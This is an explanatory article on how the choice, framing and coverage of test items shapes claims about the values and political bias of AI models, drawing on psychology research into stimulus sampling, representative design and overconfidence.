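# How the choice of test items shapes conclusions about the values of AI models

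## What does a value test for an AI model consist of?

A value test for an AI model is any procedure for inferring the model's values, preferences, moral views or biases from its responses to a set of items. An *item* is one question, scenario or choice put to a model or a person. Companies, academics and journalists run such tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. They tend to describe the results in words people use for one another, saying that a model is utilitarian, left-leaning or biased towards some group, or that it has coherent values. Every such description depends on the model's answers to particular items. Psychologists, who call items stimuli, have studied for decades how the choice of them can create, hide or reverse a finding.

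The verdicts matter to both buyers and developers of AI models. The White House memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) makes "ideological neutrality" a principle for the language models that federal agencies buy. Companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose their models' political bias, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Anthropic tests its Claude models for political even-handedness before each launch and reports scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

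### One item, many answers

A language model produces text a small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two identical requests can get different replies. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Replies often vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most likely piece. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the number of requests a server handles together, which affects the order in which it adds up numbers. A different order changes the rounding, and sometimes that changes the text.

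This randomness is partly convenient for testers. A model in a fresh conversation doesn't remember having been asked a question before, as a person would, so researchers can repeat the same item many times and record a proportion instead of a single answer. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) ran every prompt 100 times. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, on the view that a model's values are a spread of responses, which a single average would hide.

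### The main kinds of test

The easiest method is to borrow a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), 21 models rated short scenes from the Moral Foundations Vignettes survey. In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is, from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and replies with only the number.

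Moral dilemmas offer two courses of action, each with reasons in its favor. DailyDilemmas, a dataset of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, includes one about whether a woman named Emma should publicly disclose her health status. The dataset labels each action with a list of values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) explains that a model that says Emma should disclose is counted as preferring honesty, courage, compassion and several other values to independence and privacy. A single choice is therefore counted as several preferences, determined by the labels on the two actions.

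A *forced choice* makes the model pick one of the options on offer. Dilemmas often use this format too, but *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it for outcomes, which are statements about the state of the world with no story around them, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model sees two such statements, labelled A and B, and must answer with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer.

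Open-ended requests come closest to ordinary use. The model writes an essay, a joke or an explanation, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the text. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The two requests in each pair approach the same topic from opposing political sides. A healthcare pair, for instance, covers Democratic policies in one request and Republican policies in the other. The judge checks whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The judge also introduces error, though perhaps only a modest amount in this case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

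### From answers to "the model's values"

Whatever the format, the model answers items, the tester turns the answers into a score, and someone uses the score to make a claim about the model.

Mazeika and colleagues' procedure shows how much can happen in between. They ask about a pair of outcomes repeatedly, swapping the order of the options, and record how often the model picks each. Then they fit a statistical model in which every outcome has a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

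P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages lie 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. When one set of utilities reproduces most of the observed choices, the researchers describe the preferences as coherent, and from there they speak of a "value system". The percentages are observations and the utilities are a summary of them. The value system is an interpretation, and it reaches further than the 500 outcomes the team compared.

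Zhang and colleagues define a language model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that its judgements reflect "across diverse contexts". No test can include all of these contexts. A test uses a few items from an *item population*, which is all the items the conclusion is meant to cover, and the tester has to generalise from those few to the rest.

The tester also has to establish *construct validity*, meaning that the score measures the property it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Conservatism and honesty are both constructs. Testers therefore usually ask many questions about the same construct and check whether the answers are consistent.

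Questionnaires for people often include statements with opposite meanings, so that anyone who agrees with "I am tidy" should disagree with "I am messy". *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values, reports that Meyer and colleagues checked this on 56 language models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of statement correlated negatively among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively among the models (+0.61 to +0.81). Models that agreed more with the statements also tended to agree more with their opposites, which suggests that the scores mostly reflected a habit of agreeing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) concludes more generally that a scale validated on humans does not stay valid for a language model merely because the model can give plausible answers.

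Construct validity is harder to check when there is no correct answer. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) borrow a method that economists use to price things nobody sells. They had six models advise a household whether to vote for cleaner rivers at various levels of tax. A sensible adviser should say yes less often as the tax rises. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, said yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. But when asked earlier for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000, the same model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650. When two measures of the same thing disagree that much, neither is very reliable. Alexander and Kling also point out that answers that pass such checks are coherent but not necessarily right.

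### Selection, and an invented example

Before testing a model, the designer of a value test chooses which items to include, how to frame them, and what range they should cover.

Suppose a designer asks a model about ten policy proposals, and the model sides with the left on seven and with the right on three. A second designer decides that four of the questions on taxing and spending repeat a fifth, and drops those four.

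| Proposal | Model's answer | Side | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | For | Left | Kept |
| Yearly tax on large fortunes | For | Left | Dropped |
| Lower top rate of income tax | Against | Left | Dropped |
| Larger public health insurance | For | Left | Dropped |
| Higher unemployment benefits | For | Left | Dropped |
| Licences for gun owners | For | Left | Kept |
| Death penalty | Against | Left | Kept |
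| Photo identification for voters | For | Right | Kept |
| Public money for private schools | For | Right | Kept |
| Longer terms for repeat offenders | For | Right | Kept |

The first designer reports that the model leans left, 70% to 30%. The second reports that it is balanced, three against three, although the model's answers are the same. There are 35 ways to keep three of the seven left-wing answers alongside the three right-wing ones, and all of them produce this balance. The second designer need not have been dishonest, because removing similar questions is a legitimate practice. A third designer with a special interest in crime and schools could keep only the last four rows and find that the model leans right.

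We can't tell from the scores which of them is correct, because that depends on the item population, and neither of the first two designers has named one. Questions on which the parties disagree, questions voters care about and questions people put to chatbots are different populations, and the same model could lean differently in each.

Asking each question repeatedly does not close the gap between the two designers' scores either. Suppose the model gives the answer in the table 95% of the time and each designer asks every item 100 times. The first designer's expected score is 68% left and the second's is 50%. Chance variation in the answers gives each score a standard error below one percentage point, far smaller than the 18-point gap between them.

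Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the general form of this, writing about tests of ability:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Prediction variance comes from different answers to the same question. Data variance arises because questions differ, so another equally good set could have given a different result. Averaging over repeats reduces only the prediction variance. Didenko and colleagues ran each of 225 scenarios 30 times, and treating the 6,750 runs as separate observations would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Even a correct standard error assumes that the questions were drawn roughly at random, so it doesn't account for a designer picking them by hand, as the second designer did.

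### Framing

*Framing* is how an item presents its topic: the wording, the order of the options, the stated baseline, and who is asking for what. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five versions of each question, with different political slants. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian matters and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded", and the charged liberal version contains the phrase "racist border militarization". OpenAI found its models close to objective on the neutral and mildly slanted versions and moderately biased on the charged ones. Testing with only one version of each question would have produced a different result.

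A model's answers can depend on who is asking, even when the wording is identical. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton team had 160 Americans put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The team could distinguish this small shift from randomness only because they had two answers under each setting, which showed how much the replies differed when nothing about the user had changed.

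### Coverage

*Coverage* is the range of topics, situations and response formats that a test includes. In the invented example, both designers left out foreign policy and accepted only "for" or "against", and choosing differently among the ten proposals could not have fixed either limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that its own test mostly covers current US politics, uses one short request and one reply at a time, and weights every topic pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about it.

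The response format can matter as much as the topics, as research on the 2026 US midterm elections shows. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in October the research studio Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, with the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. GPT refused in 313 of its 1,437 answers and Grok in 375 of its answers, according to 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026). Convovo also found that the ChatGPT and Grok chat apps declined the same question.

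About ten days later, the Princeton team's volunteers began using their own accounts to ask ChatGPT for voting advice, without ordering it to decide. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an even broader test, in which six models carried out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues in Swedish politics. GPT mostly produced neutral and balanced texts, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

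These results are compatible because the three studies differ in country, product and what the user demands, so they don't measure the same quantity. Convovo's 97% is decent evidence of which side GPT picks when told to choose, but poor evidence of what a voter who opens ChatGPT will read, which was roughly OpenAI's objection.

### Two kinds of conclusion

Researchers draw many conclusions from value tests, but two have attracted most of the argument.

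One claim is that a model's values are coherent, meaning that its choices fit one consistent ordering of outcomes. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle and a bicycle to a lamp should also prefer the parrot to the lamp. Coherence concerns how answers relate to one another, so a model with appalling preferences can still be coherent. Mazeika and colleagues reported such coherence from their forced choices, but Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute it in *Incoherent Values?*.

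The other is that a model's values are biased in some direction, such as towards a party or a nationality. To test this, the tester adds up the answers and compares the total with a neutral point. In the ten-question example, that point was an even split, which is neutral only if a fair-minded respondent would split their answers evenly on those ten proposals.

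## Why is one example of a category not enough?

To find out whether a model favours men over women, or one nationality over another, a tester has to choose particular items to represent each category. Social psychologists do the same when they study how people react to gender, race or age. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, complained that a surprising number of them used only one example per category.

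In one illustration, researchers randomly assign volunteers to watch a video of either a man or a woman giving the same scripted speech. They find that one speaker changed more minds and conclude that the speaker's gender made the difference. But the speakers also differ in voice, looks, confidence and other traits. The design *confounds* gender with the individual speakers, meaning that both change together and the results can't separate their effects. Random assignment makes the audiences similar, but it doesn't remove the differences between the speakers.

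When an experiment uses one man and one woman to compare how persuasive men and women are, Wells and Windschitl put its effective sample size at one, however many people take part. With a thousand volunteers, researchers can measure very precisely how persuasive that man and that woman are, but they still have only one example of each sex to generalize from. *Stimulus sampling* means using several instances of a category, so that researchers don't mistake the quirks of one instance for an effect of the category. They need it whenever the instances could differ in ways that affect the result.

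Wells and Windschitl argue that an experiment comparing one video of a man with one video of a woman may not have found an effect of gender. The man may also be confident and the woman nervous. If the nervousness caused the difference in responses, there is no gender effect to generalise to other speakers. The problem is therefore one of construct validity as well as generalisation. Earlier writers had mostly accepted that such an experiment found an effect of gender, and doubted only whether other speakers would produce it too.

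The objection to using a single example applies only when the example changes along with the category. Suppose everyone sees the same photograph of a face, but half are told to judge it in relation to themselves and half in relation to other people. The face can't explain a difference between the two groups. Other faces might give a different result, but the researchers have at least measured the effect of the instructions for that face.

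### Forty-two witnesses

The best evidence in the article comes from research on child witnesses, where published findings contradicted one another. Some studies found that jurors believed young children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found that jurors believed six- to eight-year-olds more than adults. Researchers usually filmed a child or an adult giving scripted testimony and asked mock jurors how credible the witness seemed. Because the script was the same, they attributed any difference to age. But most used one child and one adult, and a few used two.

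Wells, Turtle and Luus (1989) used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses. Seven mock jurors rated each witness, for a total of 294 jurors. Ratings varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between ages. An eight-year-old picked at random had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult.

Some of that scatter must be noise, since seven jurors give only a rough average. But earlier work had already found very large differences in credibility among witnesses of the same age, and one known cause is how confident a witness seems. Contradictions in the literature are therefore to be expected, because each team compared the credibility of one child with that of one adult and reported the result as a fact about age.

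### How often one or two examples mislead

Suppose children and adults are equally credible on average. A study with one child and one adult will still find a difference if it has enough jurors, because one person is hardly ever exactly as credible as another.

With two witnesses per group, a researcher could require both children to rank above both adults, or the reverse, but this would still happen by chance one time in three. Ranked from most to least credible, two children (C) and two adults (A) can fall in six orders: CCAA, CACA, CAAC, ACCA, ACAC and AACC. If age makes no difference, all six are equally likely, and two of them, CCAA and AACC, separate the groups perfectly. The probability of a perfect separation by chance falls to one in ten with three witnesses per group and about 3% with four.

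Now suppose that adults really are more credible on average, though the groups overlap. A researcher may happen to pick an unusually convincing child and an adult who is less convincing than most, and so get a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. Wells and Windschitl knew of no name for this and called it *diametrical error*.

To see how common this could be, we can place 14 children on evenly spaced steps of credibility from 1 to 14, and 14 adults on steps 8 to 21, so that half of each group overlaps with the other. There are 14 × 14 = 196 ways to pick one child and one adult. The child on step 9 is more credible than one adult, the child on step 10 is more credible than two, and so on up to the child on step 14, who is more credible than six. In total, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 pairs (10.7%) would wrongly suggest that children are more credible than adults. In another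 seven pairs the child and the adult tie, so the study would find no difference. If the groups overlap on ten of their 14 steps (71%), the number of wrong pairs rises to 45, or nearly 23%.

Adding jurors makes this worse. With few jurors, the ratings are noisy, so a child who is only slightly more convincing than the adult often won't produce a significant difference. With many jurors, the ratings converge on the true credibility of those two people, and even a small reversal becomes significant. The chance of a diametrical error then rises towards its maximum of 10.7%. In an experiment without this flaw, adding participants makes a significant result in the wrong direction less likely.

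The quirks of individual examples can produce a large effect, though researchers sometimes assume they can't. Comparing the most credible eight-year-old with the least credible adult would show an enormous effect even if age made no difference to credibility.

A quirk of a single example can also produce a more complex pattern of results. Suppose that men in a shopping mall leave more room when they walk past Stan than past Mary, while women leave the same amount for both. Men may be reacting to something about Stan, other than his gender, that women ignore. Because a quirk doesn't have to affect everyone equally, the pattern doesn't show that gender is the cause.

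### Why researchers miss the flaw

Comparing only Fred with Mirajoul would be a poor way to test whether longer first names make people sound more intelligent. Wells and Windschitl, who invented this example, point out that comparing one man with one woman to study gender has the same flaw. They suspect that researchers accept the gender comparison because men and women seem to form natural groups, and people tend to overlook differences within such groups. An example that seems typical can also be misleading. The Rolling Stones and Beethoven, obvious choices for comparing rock with classical music, are probably closer to the ideal of each category than to its average.

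To test whether psychologists notice the problem, the pair emailed staff and students at three large public universities a description of a made-up study. In it, a researcher's two assistants, a man and a woman, asked 1,020 people in cities and small towns for directions. The man got directions from 88% of the people he asked and the woman from 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender affects whether people help. Some recipients read about "the male accomplice" and "the female accomplice", while others read the same description with the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Everyone rated how valid the conclusion was and listed any flaws that could undermine it.

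| Who replied | Saw the flaw without names | Saw the flaw with names |
|---|---|---|
| 106 undergraduates | 0% | 8% |
| 72 graduate students | Under 10% | 46% |
| 48 faculty | Under 15% | 63% |

According to the article, 92% of the faculty missed the flaw when there were no names. They were looking for problems, since every respondent listed at least one. The most common complaint was that the people approached might not have known the way. That can't explain the result, because a coin flip decided which assistant approached whom.

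With the names included, faculty and graduate students also rated the conclusion as less valid, while undergraduates barely changed their ratings. Training seems to teach psychologists the principle but not how to notice when it applies. Even those who noticed usually asked for only one or two more men and women, if they gave a number. A second pair would still leave the one-in-three chance of a clean but false ordering.

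The survey has a milder version of the problem it criticizes, since it used one invented study and one pair of names. Both groups read the same story, so the story can't explain why the groups differed. But names might reveal less in a study of something other than gender.

### The risky shift

Even a dozen examples can mislead if they are all slanted the same way. In 1961, James Stoner gave people written dilemmas about whether someone should take a gamble. Groups that discussed the dilemmas advised more risk than their members had advised alone. This was surprising because committees had a reputation for caution.

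Stoner's participants were all male graduate students of industrial management, who might not have wanted to look timid in front of their peers. Wallach, Kogan and Bem therefore repeated the study in 1962 with people to whom taking risks mattered less. They found the same shift, which was still present two to six weeks later. Explaining it became one of the most heavily studied problems in social psychology in the 1960s, according to *The Risky Shift*, a teaching note from the University of Sussex.

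Researchers kept testing new participants with the same dilemmas. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, cite this as a warning, because almost the whole literature relied on a single set of dilemmas that later proved highly unrepresentative.

Some dilemmas produce a risky shift, meaning that groups favor more risk after discussing them. In one dilemma of this kind, a writer of pulp westerns could give up a comfortable income to attempt a serious novel. Most people lean towards the novel before any discussion. Psychologists eventually wrote dilemmas on which people start out cautious. In one of these, a father of two with a secure but badly paid job is thinking of selling his life insurance to buy a speculative stock. Groups that discussed this dilemma became more cautious.

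In *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*, Jagau and Offerman (2018) note that later studies found shifts towards both risk and caution. In their experiment, they replaced the story dilemmas with simple gambles, and participants tended to move towards whatever most of their group preferred. The early experiments had therefore found a real effect of groups, but the choice of dilemmas had determined its direction.

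Westfall, Judd and Kenny conclude that researchers who repeat a study should use new items, just as they use new participants. A *resampled replication* draws these items from the same population as the original ones. Researchers can also keep the old items and add new ones, which shows whether the old ones were unusual. Either way, they often need more items than the original study used, because adding participants can't make up for having too few items.

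Repeating a study exactly, even on a large scale, doesn't show whether its result holds for other examples. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) had laboratories around the world repeat studies of 13 psychological effects with the original materials. In one study, participants imagined walking in on a man who had just rolled three dice. Those who read that he rolled three sixes guessed that he had been rolling for longer than those who read that he rolled two sixes and a three. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of 36 attempts.

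Monin and Oppenheimer, the two psychologists who discovered the effect, were pleased but unsatisfied. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), they pointed out that every laboratory had used the same dice rolls, and none had tried three threes or a lottery. They put more trust in their own experiment, which covered 16 situations in one laboratory. The effect was strong in some situations and absent in others, but it held overall.

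Nine of the other 12 effects in the project depended on a single short story or a single set of stimuli. Monin and Oppenheimer blame this partly on incentives. A researcher who goes from one story to four will probably get uneven results, which a single story can't reveal, and reviewers will want to know why the results vary. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni makes the broader complaint that few psychologists account for differences among stimuli in their statistics, and that this omission can greatly increase the number of false findings.

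### One name per group, one scenario per theory

Tests of language models are prone to the same mistake, and being easy to repeat many times makes their results look more credible. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model treats job applicants differently based on ethnicity. She submits one application under two names, Connor Walsh and Mehmet Yilmaz, a thousand times each, and the model gives Connor slightly higher ratings.

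The identical application serves the same purpose as the script in the witness studies and has the same weakness. The two names suggest different ethnic backgrounds, but they may also suggest different ages or social classes, and one may be more common or belong to someone famous. Her repeats accurately measure how the model treats Connor and Mehmet. Another tester who used Wayne Higgins and Emre Aydin might find the opposite, also with a thousand repeats and a significant result. The two could publish contradictory papers on whether the model is biased, much as the researchers on child witnesses did.

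She might also find that the model marks Mehmet down for sales jobs but not for warehouse jobs. This could come from a stereotype, but it could equally come from something about this particular name that matters more in sales, as with Stan in the mall.

A test with one scenario per moral theory has a bigger problem. Suppose a scenario about a runaway tram represents utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, and a scenario about a promise to a dying friend represents an ethics of duty. In the first, the model can let the tram kill five people or divert it so that it kills one. The model diverts the tram in 90% of runs and keeps the promise in 60%, so the tester reports that the model is more utilitarian than dutiful.

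The two scenarios differ in much more than the theory they represent, whereas the applicants at least shared an application. One scenario is about death and the other about loyalty, and doing the "right" thing requires a different sacrifice in each. The tram is also a famous puzzle, discussed for decades, so the model may be reproducing a familiar answer. The gap between 90% and 60% could reflect a moral outlook, the stakes or the fame of the puzzle.

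Wells and Windschitl suggest a simple check: report the result using the individuals' names. Researchers who had to write that people reacted more strongly to bad news from Albert than from Trixie would hesitate to add that people react more strongly to bad news from men. Reported this way, the model's results would become "it rated Connor above Mehmet" and "it diverted the tram more often than it kept the promise". Few readers would draw conclusions about ethnic groups or moral theories directly from these statements.

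A single example supports comparisons between models better than it supports claims about one model. If two models receive the same tram scenario and one diverts the tram more often, the scenario can't explain the difference, so the tester can conclude that the models handle this dilemma differently. To claim that one model is more utilitarian than the other, the tester would still need more dilemmas, because the other model might give the more utilitarian answers on the next one.

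### When one example is enough

Wells and Windschitl don't want journals to reject every study that lacks stimulus sampling. They see no need for proof when it is implausible that the instances of a category differ in any way that matters. When the instances might well differ, they ask researchers to show, or at least argue, that the chosen example is close to the middle of its category. This often saves little work, because finding the middle means measuring many examples.

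Careful matching can sometimes replace sampling. Wells and Windschitl praise Bushman's (1995) study of media violence, which compared violent and non-violent film scenes after matching them on many other features. Someone testing a model could likewise pair names that are equally common and suggest the same age and social class. But the match covers only the features the tester thought of, so readers have to judge whether the tester missed an important one.

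In other cases the researcher can swap the roles of the examples. Suppose an experiment finds that misleading questions distort people's memory of a drink can in the background of a scene, but not their memory of the main actor. This may be because people remember actors better than cans, whatever their roles in the scene. To check, the researcher can make the can central and the person peripheral for half of the participants. A researcher designing a moral test could likewise use the same broken promise in two versions of a story, one in which breaking it does more good than keeping it and one in which it does not.

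A researcher can also state the category without showing an individual, for example by telling participants only that an essay's author is a woman. Wells and Windschitl warn that people may barely notice such a label, and that they seldom learn someone's gender this way in everyday life. With a language model, the label may be too noticeable. An application that states the applicant's ethnicity for no apparent reason looks like a test of bias, and a model may respond to it as one.

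Sampling also has limits, because researchers often can't define the population of stimuli or draw from it at random. Wells and Windschitl know of no rule for how many stimuli are enough, so a critic can always ask for more. They don't think a non-random sample invalidates a study, since psychologists rarely recruit their participants at random either. Names are easy to sample because a tester can take a long list from a census or a birth register. Moral dilemmas are harder to sample because no such register exists, so the tester first has to decide what counts as one.

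## Can the choice of questions create a bias that is not there?

The dilemmas behind the risky shift misled researchers because nearly all of them leaned the same way. A larger set with the same lean would have misled them too, so the choice of items matters as well as the number. The psychologist Egon Brunswik worked on this problem in the 1940s and 1950s. His solution, *representative design*, was to choose items that preserve the features of the situations to which the result should apply, and the relations among those features.

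Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they chose their participants carefully in order to generalise to other people, but generalised to other situations without the same care. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) states the rule they were breaking, which is that researchers may generalise only to what they have sampled. In studies of how well people judge character, for example, 50 to several hundred participants often all judged the same person.

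Psychologists seldom learn as students that they should use a representative sample of stimuli. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, searched 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all of them stressed the need for a representative sample of participants, but only seven mentioned the same need for stimuli.

### Features that vary together

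Brunswik also objected to how experimenters constructed their items. In a classic perception experiment, people judge the size of several objects, all at the same distance. A bigger object then always casts a bigger image on the eye, so the experimenter can't tell whether people are responding to the object or to the image. Brunswik described the two features as artificially "tied". In ordinary life, a smaller object often casts a bigger image because it is closer, as a cup on the table can when compared with a house down the road.

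The usual remedy is a factorial design, which presents every combination of the chosen features equally often. This separates the features, but it also removes any relation they have in real cases. In a study of bail decisions, a factorial design that varied the defendant's sex and the charge would include as many women as men accused of sexual offences, which no judge has ever seen in practice. Some combinations may not occur at all, and Brunswik compared items like these to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality".

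Brunswik thought this mattered because people learn from experience which clues to trust and which tend to go together. If an experiment breaks those connections, people may respond in ways they never would outside it. He preferred to leave the connections in place and use statistics afterwards to separate the influence of each clue.

He tried this in a study of one student, published in 1944. Over four weeks, an experimenter periodically accompanied her through her daily routine, stopped her at 180 random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The experimenter then measured the object and its distance. Near and far objects, and large and small ones, therefore came up about as often as they did in her life.

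The study reverses the usual design, so it supports conclusions about the things this student encountered but not about other students. Even the conclusions about things have a weakness because, as Brunswik conceded, he had never precisely defined the population of objects. What a person looks at depends partly on what interests her. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments* (1956), Brunswik counted the study among his fully representative designs, but also wrote that his early attempts "barely scratch the surface of the problem".

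### A clue that is right 60% of the time

The best-known test of Brunswik's idea came decades later, in a dispute about whether people are overconfident. In the standard experiment, people answer questions with two options and say how confident they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). They are *calibrated* if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that they get 70% of the answers right when they are 70% confident. But when people say they are certain, they are typically right only about 80% of the time. Researchers measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and many attributed it to faults in reasoning, such as searching memory mainly for evidence that supports one's answer.

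Dhami and colleagues give an example of how the choice of questions could produce the same result. In their example, a woman knows only one useful thing about the population of American cities, which is that large cities tend to have busy airports. When asked whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, she wrongly picks Atlanta, because it has one of the world's 50 busiest airports and Baltimore doesn't. But among the 50 largest American cities, the airport clue gives the right answer 60% of the time. If she has learned this from experience, she will be 60% confident whenever she uses it.

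Her result then depends on which pairs of cities the tester picks. The numbers in the second and third rows below are invented.

| How the tester picks 100 pairs | Her average confidence | Her correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | About 60% | Calibrated |
| Mostly pairs with a surprising answer | 60% | 40% | Overconfident by 20 points |
| Mostly pairs with an obvious answer | 60% | 80% | Underconfident by 20 points |

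Her knowledge and reasoning are the same in all three rows. If the clue is right in a share *v* of all pairs and a share *q* of the chosen pairs, her overconfidence is *v* − *q*, and the tester determines *q* by choosing the pairs.

A tester can create this bias without intending to. Almost everyone wrongly answers "New York" when asked whether New York or Rome is farther north, which makes the question attractive for a quiz. Nobody would bother to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) suspected that this preference for interesting questions explained the overconfidence found in earlier studies. They knew of no study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined population.

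They did so themselves, with 80 students at the University of Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

On the general-knowledge questions, the students were right 52.9% of the time with an average confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. On the randomly drawn city pairs, they were right 71.7% of the time with an average confidence of 70.8%, so they were not overconfident on average. They were still right only 90.8% of the time when they were certain, but they were too cautious at the lower end of the confidence scale, and the two errors offset each other.

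Some students had received a warning about overconfidence, and some could win 20 marks in cash or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. Neither the warning nor the prizes reduced overconfidence, but changing the questions did.

The students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly in each set of 50. Their estimates were too low by only about one on the general-knowledge questions, where they were overconfident about single answers, and by about nine on the city pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted both results. They argued that people expect a quiz to contain trick questions and allow for this when they estimate their total, but not when they judge a single answer.

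### Were the random questions just easier?

The two sets differed in difficulty as well as in how the researchers chose them. Earlier studies had found a *hard–easy effect*, in which people are more overconfident on harder questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that this effect could explain the whole result, since the students got 72% of the city questions right and only 53% of the others.

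Gigerenzer and colleagues had already selected 50 city questions as difficult as the general-knowledge ones, and the students were overconfident on these too. That rules out the subject matter as the cause. But selecting city questions because many people got them wrong makes the set both harder and less representative, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unrepresentative selection.

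Random questions that are also hard are a better test. Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked which had the larger population, among other questions. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) reports that people were 75% confident in their answers about population and right 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident on harder topics.

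Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary of about 25 data sets with randomly drawn questions. People were overconfident in all five sets where they got at most 65% right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right, by 5 points on average. Gigerenzer's theory implied that random sampling would remove this hard–easy effect, but it did not, and Brenner and colleagues concluded that difficulty mattered more than selection.

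To explain the effect, Tversky proposes in his project report *Decision Under Conflict* (1992) that people focus on how strong evidence looks and pay too little attention to how reliable it is. For instance, they notice how warm a letter of recommendation is more than how credible its writer is. This makes them overconfident when the evidence is striking but unreliable.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, replied with a review of 130 data sets. They classed a data set as representative only if the study's researchers reported defining a population and drawing items from it at random, and they classed all the others as selected.

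| Average across data sets | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
| Size of the error in either direction | 10 points | 3 points |

The first row is the most informative. Average confidence was the same for both kinds of set, as if people were applying the same knowledge to both, but the share of correct answers differed by 8 points. The last row shows that large errors in opposite directions weren't cancelling out in the representative sets.

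To answer the objection about difficulty, Juslin and colleagues compared only hard question sets, matched so that people got 65% right in both the selected and the representative sets. Overconfidence averaged 10 points in the 29 selected sets and 5 points in the 12 representative ones. Contrary to Brenner and colleagues, the way researchers chose the questions affected overconfidence even at equal difficulty, but people were still somewhat overconfident on hard questions drawn at random.

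Juslin and colleagues attribute much of what remained to how researchers measure overconfidence. One cause is the confidence scale, which runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets only half the answers right can't appear underconfident, and someone who gets them all right can't appear overconfident. Any random error in using the scale therefore pushes the results towards a hard–easy effect.

Another cause is that the percentage of correct answers is used to measure both how hard the questions are and how overconfident people are. Suppose four people are each 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. By luck, two score 80% and two score 70%. The first two seem to have had easy questions and to be underconfident by 5 points, and the others seem to have had hard questions and to be overconfident by 5 points. The result looks like a perfect hard–easy effect, although nobody has a bias.

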